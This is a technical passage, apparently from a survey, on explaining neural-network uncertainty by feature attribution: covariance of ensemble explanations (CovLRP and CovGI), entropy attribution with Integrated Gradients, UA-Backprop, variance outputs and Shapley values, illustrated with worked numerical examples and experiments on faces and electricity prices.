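This rule comes from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, in which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) wanted to explain why a network rates two images as similar. Their similarity score multiplies the two images' activations neuron by neuron and adds up the products. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP on each of those neurons for both images and adds up the outer products of the resulting relevance scores. They derived it from a second-order version of Deep Taylor Decomposition, in which relevance passes between pairs of neurons,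 and proved that the outer products give the same result without tracking every pair. They add that other explanation methods could replace LRP, but this derivation would not cover them.

For linear models, the outer product follows from algebra. For deep networks, the Taylor argument supports it if the base method is LRP, with the approximations that Deep Taylor Decomposition always makes. If the base method is IG or something else, the outer product is a convention, and the reason to use it is the properties it preserves.

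The last step puts the pieces together. Let R_im be the attribution of feature i in member m, and R̄_i its average over the members. Then

Σ_{m,m′} b_{mm′}·R_im·R_jm′ = (1/M) Σ_m R_im·R_jm − R̄_i·R̄_j = (1/M) Σ_m (R_im − R̄_i)(R_jm − R̄_j).

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two features' attributions across the ensemble, so the explanation of s² is

E(s²; xxᵀ) = Cov_m(E(y_m; x)).

Bley and colleagues name each version after its base method. CovLRP uses LRP, and CovGI uses Gradient × Input.

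The covariance matrix distinguishes the two sets of house models, which had the same predictions and the same average attributions. In the first set, the attributions are 210, 240 and 270 for size and always −30 for age, so the variance for size is 600 and every other entry of the matrix is zero. In the second set, the attributions are always 240 for size and are −60, −30 and 0 for age, so the 600 is the variance for age instead.

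### Four properties

Bley and colleagues prove four propositions about the matrix. The first is conservation, meaning that the entries of the matrix add up to s² if each member's attributions add up to its prediction. This follows from the rule that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts.

The second is preservation of irrelevance. If a feature gets zero attribution in every member, its row and column are zero, so it contributes nothing to the uncertainty, alone or together with another feature. The converse is false. Every model in the first set of house models uses age, but age has a zero row because they all use it in the same way.

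The third proposition covers linear models without a bias, explained by multiplying weights by inputs. If w_i is the weight of feature i, the entry for features i and j is

Cov_m(w_i, w_j) · x_i · x_j.

A feature contributes to the uncertainty on its own if its input value is nonzero and its weight varies across ensemble members. Two features contribute jointly if both values are nonzero and their weights are correlated across members. When both values are positive, the joint entry is positive if members with a high weight for one feature tend to have a high weight for the other, and negative if they tend to have a low one.

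The fourth proposition extends this to piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU, explained by Gradient × Input. The matrix is then

½ · ∇²s²(x) ⊙ xxᵀ,

where ∇²s² is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of s², and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. To see why, differentiate y_m·y_m′ twice. Within a region where both members are linear, their own second derivatives are zero, which leaves only products of first derivatives. For the models 2x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ + x₂, s² is x₁². Half its second derivative is 1, and multiplying by x₁² gives 1 at the input (1, 1). The covariance of (2, 1) and (4, 1) gives the same number.

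This form needs only one gradient per ensemble member, with no second derivatives. But it inherits the noise of Gradient × Input, so Bley and colleagues prefer CovLRP. However, the fourth proposition doesn't apply to CovLRP when γ is above zero.

### Back to one number per feature

A matrix over pairs of features is hard to display as a heatmap, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. The diagonal summary keeps the variance of each feature's attribution and ignores the interactions. The marginal summary splits every interaction equally between its two features, so a feature's marginal value is the sum of its row in the matrix. This equals the covariance between the feature's attribution and the sum of all the attributions.

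Two linear ensembles with two members each show how far the summaries can differ. In the first, the explanations are (2, 1) and (4, 1), so the predictions are 3 and 5 and s² is 1. Feature 1's attribution is 1 below its average in one member and 1 above it in the other, and feature 2's is the same in both. The covariance matrix therefore has a 1 in the diagonal entry for feature 1 and zeros elsewhere, and both summaries attribute all the uncertainty to feature 1.

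In the second ensemble, the explanations are (2, 1) and (4, −1). Both predictions are 3, so s² is 0. Feature 1 still deviates from its mean by −1 and 1, while feature 2 deviates by 1 and −1. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1. The four entries 1, 1, −1 and −1 add up to zero, as conservation requires. For each feature, the diagonal summary is 1 and the marginal summary is 0.

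The table adds two more ensembles for comparison:

| Explanations of the two members | Predictions | s² | Covariance of the two features | Diagonal summary | Marginal summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (4, 1) | 3, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (2, 1) and (4, −1) | 3, 3 | 0 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (2, 1) and (5, 0) | 3, 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| (2, 1) and (3, 2) | 3, 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

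The marginal summary always adds up to s² if the explanations are conservative. Its values for individual features can be negative. In the third row, feature 2 gets −0.5 because the members' disagreement about it partly offsets their larger disagreement about feature 1. The diagonal is never negative, so it cannot show that a feature reduces uncertainty. Its total can be greater than s², as in the second and third rows, or less, as in the fourth.

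A user who sees only the diagonal for the second ensemble would wrongly conclude that two features are causing doubt about a prediction on which the members agree completely. The diagonal is still useful as a warning that this agreement may not hold for other inputs. If the input is (1, 1) and the weights are therefore (2, 1) and (4, −1), s² equals (x₁ − x₂)², so the members agree only when the two features are equal. Setting x₂ to zero changes the predictions to 2 and 4 and raises s² to 1.

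Someone deciding whether to accept this one prediction needs s² and the marginal summary. The diagonal is often more helpful for deciding what data to collect next, because it shows which features the members have not learned to use in the same way. In either case, displaying the diagonal without s² next to it is risky.

Cancellation is likely when features carry overlapping information. Large houses usually have many rooms, so one network may rely mostly on size and another mostly on the number of rooms, and both can fit the training data. The two networks will agree about ordinary houses but disagree about a huge house with two rooms. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) makes the general point that many settings of a network's weights perform equally well but lead to different attributions.

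Bley and colleagues favour the diagonal, which scored better in their feature-flipping tests. They tentatively suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and are reliable only close to the original input, so they become misleading once the test has changed several features. The second ensemble fits this explanation, since setting either feature to zero changes the covariance from −1 to 0 but leaves the other feature's variance at 1.

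When Gradient × Input is used on networks without biases, the marginal summary is also exactly half the result of applying Gradient × Input directly to s². Anything CovGI adds to this simpler calculation must therefore come from the individual entries of the covariance matrix.

### The same numbers under another name

In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) compute the diagonal for a different purpose. They study Gaussian processes, which predict with a probability distribution over functions. Since the function is uncertain, so are its Shapley values, and the paper derives a formula for the values' covariance matrix. It treats the variances on the diagonal as the uncertainty of the explanation. It also proves that the variance of a Shapley value generally differs from the Shapley value of the variance, and that only the second explains the model's variance.

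In the second ensemble, the variances of the Shapley values differ from the Shapley values of the variance, if removing a feature means setting it to zero. The two features' Shapley values are 2 and 1 in one member and 4 and −1 in the other, so each feature's values have a variance of 1. The Shapley values of the variance average how much adding each feature changes the ensemble's variance, over both orders of adding them. Adding feature 1 first raises the variance from 0 to 1, and adding feature 2 then lowers it to 0. In the opposite order the features swap roles, so each gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In any linear ensemble, the variances of the Shapley values are the diagonal summary, and the Shapley values of the variance are the marginal summary.

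By the standard of Chau and colleagues, the diagonal measures the uncertainty of the explanation, and the marginal summary explains the uncertainty of the prediction. That seems right for a single input. The full matrix contains both, so it is worth keeping when there are few enough features.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) also interpret the variation as a property of the explanation. In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they draw many networks from a distribution over the weights, explain each one, and summarise the results for each feature with statistics such as the mean, variance and quantiles. They tested this on a 15-class classifier of faults in electrical power signals, where the disturbed part of each signal is known. The average explanation from a deep ensemble matched the disturbed parts better than a single network's explanation,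 although the improvement depended on the type of fault. This is evidence that averaging over members makes an explanation of the prediction more accurate. They did not test whether the variances identify the cause of the uncertainty.

### Faces with hats and eyeglasses

Bley and colleagues tested the method by creating a known cause of uncertainty. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for visible features such as hats. They removed every photograph with eyeglasses from the training data and trained five VGG-16 networks to classify the remaining faces as male or female. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the removed photographs. They repeated the procedure with hats.

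Their test set consisted of 30,000 CelebA photographs with masks that outline each feature. Fine-tuning raised test accuracy from 97.9 to 98.2 percent for eyeglasses and from 98.0 to 98.3 percent for hats. For each omitted feature, they selected the 100 test photographs with that feature whose uncertainty fell the most, computed the diagonal of CovLRP, and added up the relevance inside each mask.

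Before fine-tuning, the omitted feature was a main source of uncertainty, and it accounted for most of the reduction afterwards. Heatmaps of individual photographs showed the same pattern. This is encouraging because the ensemble's training gives strong reason to expect the regions showing that feature to matter, and the method had no information about which feature was missing.

Choosing the photographs with the largest reduction guarantees that total uncertainty falls, but not that it falls inside the right mask. The experiment used only CovLRP, so a simpler method might have found the hats and eyeglasses just as well. It also had no control ensemble fine-tuned on the same number of other photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.3-percentage-point gain came from adding the missing feature. The results support using the method to find gaps in training data more strongly than they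 support the claim that this requires covariance.

### Electricity prices in a storm

In the second application, the cause of the uncertainty was not known in advance. Bley and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks to predict the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany. The inputs were hourly prices for the previous 48 hours, renewable production and electricity demand for the previous 24, and forecasts of production and demand for the next 24. They trained the networks on data from 2019 and validated them on data from 2020. Each of the 24 outputs has its own variance and covariance matrix, so they summed the variances and summed the matrices.

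The first example covers 9 to 11 February 2020, when Storm Sabine produced extremely high wind power. On the diagonal, negative past prices contributed to the uncertainty. Renewable production contributed strongly, especially at night, and so did low demand at night and on the Sunday. Off the diagonal, high renewable production and low demand had a strong positive interaction around midnight.

That interaction led them to suspect residual demand, which was not among the inputs. Residual demand is electricity demand minus renewable production, the amount that other power plants must supply. When it is very low, fossil-fuel plants have to cut their output, which is expensive, and some producers prefer to sell below cost. Prices then depend less on supply and demand and become harder to predict.

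The linear case shows why residual demand would appear as an interaction. Suppose each network predicts c × (demand − renewables), with both inputs standardised, and c has a variance of 1 across the networks. If renewables are at 2 and demand is at −1, the diagonal entries are 4 and 1, and the interaction, which is twice the covariance of 2, adds 4. The total variance is 9, the square of the residual demand of −3. If both inputs are at 2, the interaction is −8 and cancels the diagonal entries of 4 and 4. The diagonal alone would show two separate causes in both cases.

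To check the idea, they compared residual demand with uncertainty throughout February 2020. Uncertainty was higher when residual demand was lower, and the combined contribution of renewables and demand was consistently high when residual demand was lowest. This makes residual demand a plausible driver of uncertainty, but the check covers only one stormy month. The correlation could also have been found without any attribution method once somebody had thought to look for it, so CovLRP's contribution was to suggest combining renewables and demand.

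The interpretation of s² is more doubtful. Bley and colleagues use s², which measures disagreement among networks, as a measure of price volatility, arguing that a network trained to predict volatility directly may be overconfident on unfamiliar data. But ten networks trained on 2019 could disagree about a storm simply because their training data included few such days. More data would then reduce s² even if prices remained volatile. The covariance matrix explains the disagreement in either case but cannot show whether it comes from volatile prices or too little data.

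### Cost and extensions

The method needs one explanation per member, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. The full matrix can be a bigger problem than the explanations. The electricity model has 144 inputs and therefore 10,296 pairs of different inputs. Bley and colleagues kept the display readable by considering only values from the same hour and combining them over six-hour intervals. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would need a matrix with about 2.5 billion entries. Both summaries can be calculated directly from the members' explanations, without building the matrix.

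Schiller and colleagues (2026) made the most direct use of the method. They considered deep ensembles too computationally demanding and applied the diagonal summary to Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect. For classifiers, their s² is the variance of a probability, so conservation requires each explanation to divide up that probability, not the score that enters the softmax. For example, two members may give one class scores of 10 and 20 and every other class a score of 0. The variance of the scores is 25, but both probabilities are almost 1, so there is practically no uncertainty to explain.

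They also derive a formula that approximates the diagonal for dropout without repeated passes. Dropout with probability p gives activation a_j a variance of p(1 − p)·a_j². If J_ij is the derivative of feature i's attribution with respect to a_j, the approximate uncertainty attribution of feature i is

u_i = p(1 − p) · Σ_j J_ij² · a_j².

For example, in the two-neuron network without biases, f = h₁ + 2·h₂, with input (2, 1), LRP-0 sends (2, 1) to the inputs through h₁ and (4, −2) through h₂. With p = 0.1, the formula gives attribution variances of 0.09 × (2² + 4²) = 1.8 for x₁ and 0.09 × (1² + 2²) = 0.45 for x₂. The covariance of the two attributions is 0.09 × (2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −0.54. Adding it to each variance gives the marginal summary, 1.26 for x₁ and −0.09 for x₂. These add up to 1.17, the variance of the output.

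The formula is exact here because dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the relevance depends linearly on which neurons remain. When dropout acts on several layers, the formula is only a first-order approximation, and Schiller and colleagues warn that large activations can make it unreliable. They use the formula as a reference for judging the sampled attributions, not to replace them.

Adding up the variances of several outputs, as in the electricity model, ignores how the outputs vary together. The sum can be the same whether the networks disagree about midnight and 1 a.m. independently or always overestimate or underestimate both hours together, but errors in the same direction are worse for somebody buying electricity for the whole night. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this dependence by using Shapley values to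 attribute the entropy of the joint prediction. The outer-product rule could also be applied to the covariance between two outputs, since it is again a weighted sum of products of predictions.

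## Attributing the uncertainty score directly

The covariance method explains predictions and then derives an uncertainty attribution from those explanations. A simpler idea is to treat the uncertainty score as one more function of the input and apply IG, LRP or Shapley values to it. The score then doesn't have to be a variance. This matters for classifiers, whose uncertainty researchers usually measure by entropy,

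H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. In an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities has two parts. The average entropy of the members estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, known as the mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one member gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Each member's entropy is 0.33, and the remaining 0.37 is epistemic. If both members had assigned 0.5 to each class, the total would still be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric.

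### Where the path starts and where it goes

In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2022) applied IG to the entropy of image classifiers' predictions. In one photograph given to a dog-or-cat classifier, the regions that raised the entropy included a leash and a human hand. This attribution is plausible, but IG in this simple form did poorly in their quantitative tests, and they see problems with both the baseline and the path.

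If the baseline is itself uncertain, IG can fail to explain why a prediction is uncertain. For example, a small classifier gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂)). At the input (3, 1), this probability is 0.88 and the entropy is 0.37, but at (0, 0) the entropy is 0.69. IG with a zero baseline therefore divides a change of −0.33 between the two features, giving −0.49 to x₁ and 0.16 to x₂. These values explain why the prediction is less uncertain than it would be for a blank input, but the user wanted to know why it is uncertain at all.

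Perez and colleagues instead use a counterfactual as the baseline, a similar input that the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty. In the example, the nearest input with a probability of 99.75 percent is (5, −1), where the entropy is 0.02. With this baseline, IG attributes 0.17 to each feature. x₁ is too low for a confident prediction, and x₂ is too high by the same amount.

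To find such a counterfactual for an image, they use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The method then takes four steps:

1. Starting from the code of the original image, gradient descent looks for a code z⁰ whose decoded image the classifier assigns to the predicted class with near certainty. The search penalises images far from the original and codes that are unlikely under the autoencoder.
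2. A second search, without the certainty condition, finds the code z that best reconstructs the original.
3. The path runs in a straight line from z⁰ to z in the space of codes, and the decoder turns each point on it into an image.
4. A short straight segment in pixel space joins the reconstruction to the original image.

If δ(α) is the image at point α of the path, pixel i receives

∫₀¹ ∂H(δ(α))/∂δ_i · dδ_i(α)/dα dα.

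The attributions add up to the change in entropy along the path. This change is close to the image's whole entropy because the entropy at the start of the path is near zero.

The total attribution depends only on the two endpoints, but how it is divided among the pixels depends on the path between them. On a straight line in pixel space, the halfway point between a smiling and an unsmiling face is an overlay of the two images. The classifier wasn't trained on such images, so its gradients there are of little use for explaining its output on real faces. Images decoded from a latent space stay closer to the training data.

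The experiments separate the effect of the baseline from that of the path. Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels with the highest attributions and recorded the largest fall in entropy within the first 5 percent of the image's information. On handwritten digits, entropy fell by 51 percent with plain IG and by 87 percent with a counterfactual baseline, whether the path was straight or generated. For a network that detects smiles, it fell by 8 percent with plain IG, 18 percent with the counterfactual baseline and a straight path, and 32 percent with the generated path. The baseline therefore accounts for the gain on simple images, while the path matters for faces. The path helped much less, however, for eyebrows and bags under the eyes.

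The attribution now depends on a second model, the autoencoder, and retraining it could change the explanation even if the classifier stays the same. With a fixed autoencoder, the result is repeatable because the searches use no random numbers. In the tests on digits and clothing, average performance barely changed once the latent code had about 16 dimensions. The counterfactual also depends on the classifier, so the attributions are no longer linear across models. They are still linear across different scores on the same path, so Perez and colleagues obtain epistemic attributions by subtracting the aleatoric attributions from those for total entropy.

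### Passing entropy back through the softmax

Training an autoencoder and running a search for every image is slow. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced UA-Backprop, which needs neither. It passes the uncertainty back from the score to the class probabilities, then to the logits (the scores that enter the softmax), and then to the pixels.

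The first step is exact because entropy is a sum over classes. If ḡ_j is the members' average probability for class j, that class contributes −ḡ_j · log ḡ_j to the total entropy. Subtracting the average of −g_j · log g_j over the members, where g_j is a single member's probability for class j, gives the class's epistemic contribution, U_j.

In the second step, each member's logits share U_j. The share of logit i is

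c_ij = exp(D_ij/τ₁) / Σ_k exp(D_kj/τ₁), with D_ij = (∂g_j/∂z_i)/g_j,

where τ₁ is a temperature that controls how evenly the shares fall. D_ij is 1 − g_j for the class's own logit and −g_i for any other. In the two-member example, each class contributes 0.184 of the epistemic 0.368. With τ₁ at 0.55, the value used for colour images, the logits of the member that answered 0.9 and 0.1 receive 0.115 and 0.253. Most of the uncertainty goes to the logit of the class that this member considers unlikely.

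The last step needs a map for each logit that shows how much each pixel matters to it. Wang and colleagues use FullGrad, which combines the absolute value of Gradient × Input with similar terms for the biases. They apply a second softmax to make each map sum to 1. To get the final attribution, they weight each map by its logit's uncertainty, add the maps up and average over the members.

The method satisfies completeness, but the proof uses only the fact that the shares add up to 1 at each step, so it would also hold for random or uniform pixel maps. Completeness therefore only fixes the scale of the attributions here, whereas in IG it follows from integrating the function's actual gradients and so reflects the function's calculation. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so a pixel that the network ignores still gets a small positive share, even though Wang and colleagues list sensitivity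 among the method's properties.

They require all attributions to be positive, on the grounds that every imperfect feature adds to uncertainty. Their attributions therefore cannot show that a clear part of an image reduces uncertainty, whereas Integrated Gradients applied to entropy can.

The experiments used ensembles of five networks on four image collections. Blurring up to 2 or 5 percent of the pixels reduced epistemic uncertainty by an average of 61 percent with UA-Backprop, 58 percent with a version of IG that uses a blurred path, 57 percent with FullGrad applied directly to the uncertainty, and 56 percent with IG. The blurred-path version did better on two of the four collections.

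In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced a 10-by-10-pixel patch of each image with the corresponding patch of a training image, so they knew which region had changed. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and checked whether the patch with the highest average attribution overlapped the replaced patch by more than half. It did in 26 percent of cases for UA-Backprop, 23 percent for FullGrad and 8 percent for IG. FullGrad is the most informative comparison because UA-Backprop uses it for its last step. The special treatment of the softmax seems to help only a little.

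They also used the maps to retrain networks on small samples of 500 to 4,000 images, giving more weight to some regions. Average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 51.4 percent with these maps and to 50.7 percent with IG maps. The method's clearest advantage is speed, as it explained a small colour image in 0.46 seconds, compared with 4.06 for the blurred path and 18.43 for CLUE, an earlier method that compares an image with a generated version the model is more certain about.

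### Can LRP explain uncertainty?

Wang and colleagues left LRP out of their comparison. They write that LRP has "no direct extension for the uncertainties" because it explains the value of an output, while uncertainty concerns variation between outputs. They add that entropy and softmax do not fit the architectures that LRP often requires.

LRP can explain the variance of an ensemble's predictions directly. Bley and colleagues extended LRP in two ways. One takes the covariance of the members' LRP explanations, which turns explanations of individual predictions into an explanation of how the predictions vary. The other, which they used as a baseline, adds a layer on top of the ensemble with one neuron per member. Each neuron computes (y_m − ȳ)², treating the mean ȳ as a constant. Averaging these values gives the variance s², and LRP can start from that output.

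This added layer extends LRP directly, but it explains the members' predictions instead of their deviations from the mean. Member m receives relevance (y_m − ȳ)²/M, which LRP then divides among the inputs in the proportions that explain y_m. The two sets of house models, both with a variance of 600, show the consequence.

| Method | Members disagree about size: size, age, bias | Members disagree about age: size, age, bias |
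|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, mean inside the activation function | 553, −70, 117 | 561, −78, 117 |
| LRP-0, mean as a bias | 600, 0, 0 | 0, 600, 0 |
| Covariance, marginal summary | 600, 0, 0 | 0, 600, 0 |

The attributions in the first row are nearly the same for both sets, and they attribute the uncertainty to size even when the members agree completely about size. Bley and colleagues used LRP-γ instead of LRP-0, but LRP-γ also divides relevance according to the prediction.

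The second row shows that a small change solves the problem. If −ȳ is part of the output neuron's bias, the neuron's input is y_m − ȳ, and LRP-0 divides by that number instead of y_m. With R_im for the attribution of feature i in member m, the result is

(1/M) Σ_m (y_m − ȳ) · R_im,

which is the covariance of the feature's attribution with the prediction. If the explanations are conservative, that is the marginal summary. So the two extensions can agree, provided that LRP-0 handles the top layer and the biases keep their share.

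### A separate output for noise

Neither extension covers aleatoric uncertainty, because s² measures only disagreement. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues make this objection to the covariance method and propose a simple alternative. They give a regression network a second output that estimates the variance of the noise, and explain that output with IG, LRP or SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values.

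The network first learns to predict the mean in the usual way. Training then switches to the loss

log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)²/σ̂²,

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the two outputs. For a given squared error, this loss is lowest when σ̂² equals that error, so over many similar examples the second output learns the average squared error. An existing network needs only one extra set of weights in its last layer and some further training.

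Iversen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the mean and 5 determined the noise. For the most uncertain inputs, all three explainers ranked the five noise features at the top and gave them about half of the total attribution. For the least uncertain inputs, the ranking remained good, but the noise features' share fell to about a fifth with IG and LRP, while it stayed at about 60 percent with SHAP.

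Another test used images containing two handwritten digits, a white one that set the mean of the label and a grey one that set its standard deviation. LRP focused most strongly on the grey digit, and IG was the only version that did not focus on it. This is further evidence that LRP can explain uncertainty once the network has an output for it.

A variance output has the opposite limitation from an ensemble, because its training data doesn't determine what it should output for unfamiliar inputs. The two approaches can be combined. An ensemble's total variance is the average noise estimate plus s², so one can average the attributions of the noise outputs and add the covariance attribution, while keeping the two parts separate for the user.

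*Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) objects that explaining a predicted standard deviation is "rather coarse". The reasons a house might sell for far more than predicted may differ from the reasons it might sell for far less, and a single number for the spread merges them. The paper's network takes a random vector as an extra input, so running it with about 1,000 different vectors produces a sample of possible outcomes. To explain one part of the distribution, such as its upper tail, the method averages the feature attributions over the vectors whose outcomes fall there.

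### Shapley values of entropy

IG needs gradients, which decision trees don't have. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to explain the uncertainty of any model that supplies an estimate of it. In one example, the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to X, although Z determines how uncertain the prediction is.

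The definition depends on how the features not yet added are handled. One option is to compute the entropy of the outcome given only the features added so far, in which case the attributions add up to H(Y|x) − H(Y), the change in entropy from knowing the whole input. The other is to fill in the missing features from the data, compute the entropy for each completed input, and average. The attributions then add up to the entropy at this input minus the average entropy over all inputs.

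The two definitions can give completely different attributions. Suppose one feature is a fair coin that determines the outcome exactly. Under the first definition, the feature gets −0.69 because learning the coin removes 0.69 nats of entropy. Under the second, it gets zero because the entropy is zero whichever way the coin lands. Watson and colleagues use the second definition in all their experiments because it requires only one uncertainty model, whereas the first requires a distribution for every subset of features. In practice, the method is therefore a Shapley attribution of the uncertainty score, and it describes how the input differs from a typical one.

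In one experiment, five features controlled the noise in an outcome and five others controlled its mean. Shapley values computed from a tree model of the variance were close to zero for the features that affected only the mean. In another experiment, noise was added to one feature in the test data of four tabular datasets, and the method attributed the extra entropy to that feature.

Shapley values usually take a lot of computation. Fast algorithms exist for trees, but most other models require sampling or other approximations. Filling in missing features can also create unrealistic inputs, the same problem that led Perez and colleagues to use a generated path.

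*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* extends the averaged definition to models that predict several quantities in order, such as hourly prices. It defines three scores: the entropy of each output alone, the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the joint entropy of all outputs. Each feature's attributions for the conditional entropies add up to its attribution for the joint entropy, which shows at which hours the feature's effect on the joint entropy arises.

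Explaining the joint entropy can reveal effects that separate explanations miss. Suppose two hourly prices each have a variance of 1, and a feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.9. The entropy of each price is unchanged, so separate explanations assign the feature zero relevance, but the joint entropy falls by 0.83. The variance of the two prices' sum also rises from 2 to 3.8, so someone buying electricity for both hours faces more risk despite the lower entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the possible forecasts are, and a decision may depend on a different quantity, such as the variance of the sum.

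### Which measures each approach can explain

| Approach | Uncertainty it can explain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| IG on the score | Any differentiable score | A baseline with little uncertainty |
| Generated path (Perez and colleagues) | Entropy and its aleatoric and epistemic parts | An autoencoder and a search per input |
| UA-Backprop (Wang and colleagues) | Entropy and its aleatoric and epistemic parts | A classifier with a softmax |
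| Variance output (Iversen and colleagues) | Noise variance in regression | Additional training |
| Shapley values (Watson and colleagues) | Any score, including entropy | Few features, a tree model or sampling |
| Covariance of explanations (Bley and colleagues) | Variance across an ensemble | One explanation per member |

The covariance method looks the most restricted, since entropy is not a sum of products of predictions. For epistemic uncertainty the restriction is milder than it seems. When the members differ only slightly, the mutual information is approximately

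½ Σ_c Var_m(p_c)/p̄_c,

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c. This is a weighted sum of variances, so if one treats the weights as constants, the covariance method can explain each variance and add up the results. Even for the strongly divided members in the first example, the approximation gives 0.32, against a true value of 0.37. It needs a separate explanation for every class, and it offers nothing for aleatoric uncertainty.

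### Where the approaches meet

If the target is s², one can compare direct attribution with the covariance method exactly. Take an ensemble of linear models y_m = w_mᵀx without biases, and let C be the covariance matrix of the weights across the members. Then

s² = xᵀCx,

and its gradient at the point αx is 2α·Cx. IG with a zero baseline averages this along the path. Since the average of 2α between 0 and 1 is 1, the attribution is

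IG_i(s²) = x_i · (Cx)_i = Σ_j C_ij · x_i · x_j.

The entries of the covariance attribution are C_ij · x_i · x_j, so the sum on the right is the total of row i. Applying IG to s² therefore gives exactly the marginal summary. Gradient × Input gives twice as much because it uses only the gradient at the input, 2Cx.

For example, if the members' explanations are (2, 1) and (5, 0) at the input (1, 1), IG on s² gives (1.5, −0.5) and Gradient × Input gives (3, −1).

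The same result holds for ReLU networks without biases if the members' explanations come from Gradient × Input or IG with a zero baseline. Scaling the input by α scales every prediction by α and s² by α², so the gradient of s² again grows in proportion to α along the path.

The results can differ when the baseline x̃ is not zero. In a linear model, IG attributes w_i·(x_i − x̃_i) to feature i, and *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that uncertainty about this attribution grows with the feature's distance from the baseline. With d = x − x̃, the marginal summary of these explanations is d_i·(Cd)_i, while IG on s² gives d_i·(Cd)_i + 2·d_i·(Cx̃)_i. The extra term disappears if the members agree at the baseline, because s²(x̃) = 0 implies Cx̃ = 0. This is another reason to start from an input with no uncertainty, as Perez and colleagues do.

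For linear ensembles, the two camps agree on how to calculate an attribution that adds up to s², but differ over whether to report disagreement that cancels between features. For the explanations (2, 1) and (4, −1), IG on s² gives zero to both features, while the diagonal summary gives 1 to each. Direct attribution discards this information about single features, and no path from zero can recover it in a single list of scores that adds up to s². In deep networks with biases, the methods also use different paths and propagation rules, so their scores can differ for several reasons.

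Some models define uncertainty as a sum over features, so each term is that feature's attribution. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* defines the score as Σ_j ω_j·|x_j − x̂_j|, where x̂_j is the network's reconstruction of feature j and ω_j is the feature's share of the explanation of the prediction. For one patient in a lung cancer study, the yes-or-no feature "smoker" accounted for 0.48 of a score of 0.916, and an oncologist commented that the model needed to know how much the patient smoked. The attribution is exact by definition, but the score needs to be tested as a measure of uncertainty.

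*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. The predictive variance is then the sum of the networks' variances, so the diagonal and marginal summaries are the same. This holds only because the method's approximation treats the networks' weights as independent. If a model predicts house prices from size and number of rooms, and these carry overlapping information, the data may determine their combined effect well but their separate effects poorly. The approximation leaves out the negative covariance between the two effects, so it can give a high variance for a price that the data determine well.

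## What determinism, linearity and conservation each contribute

For the covariance method, Schiller and colleagues accept LRP and IG, which they regard as linear and conserving, but not LIME or sampled Shapley values. Bley and colleagues disagree, writing that there is "no specific restriction" on the explainer. Neither paper examines the effects of determinism, linearity and conservation separately, but short calculations can separate them. These calculations also show that neither LRP nor IG fully satisfies all three properties.

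### Where the properties enter the derivation

Expanding s² into products of predictions is algebra and doesn't depend on any property of the explainer. Explaining that sum by explaining each product assumes that the rule for explaining products is linear, but the method that explains a single member doesn't have to be. Bley and colleagues then define the explanation of a product as an outer product. Their proof that the weighted outer products add up to a covariance matrix works for any lists of numbers, even random ones.

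Conservation is needed only afterwards, to prove that the matrix sums to s². The entries of an outer product sum to the product of the two lists' totals, which equals y_m·y_m′ only if each list sums to its member's prediction. Without conservation, the matrix sums to the variance of the members' total attributions. So Bley and colleagues are right that the formula accepts any explainer, and Schiller and colleagues are right that without conservation it may explain something other than s². The derivation does not use determinism.

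The linearity of the explainer matters for a reason neither paper gives. One could also explain each member's deviation from the mean, y_m − ȳ, and average the outer product of each explanation with itself. This produces the same matrix only if the explanation of a difference is the difference of the explanations, which is true of a linear explainer. Anything the members have in common then cancels.

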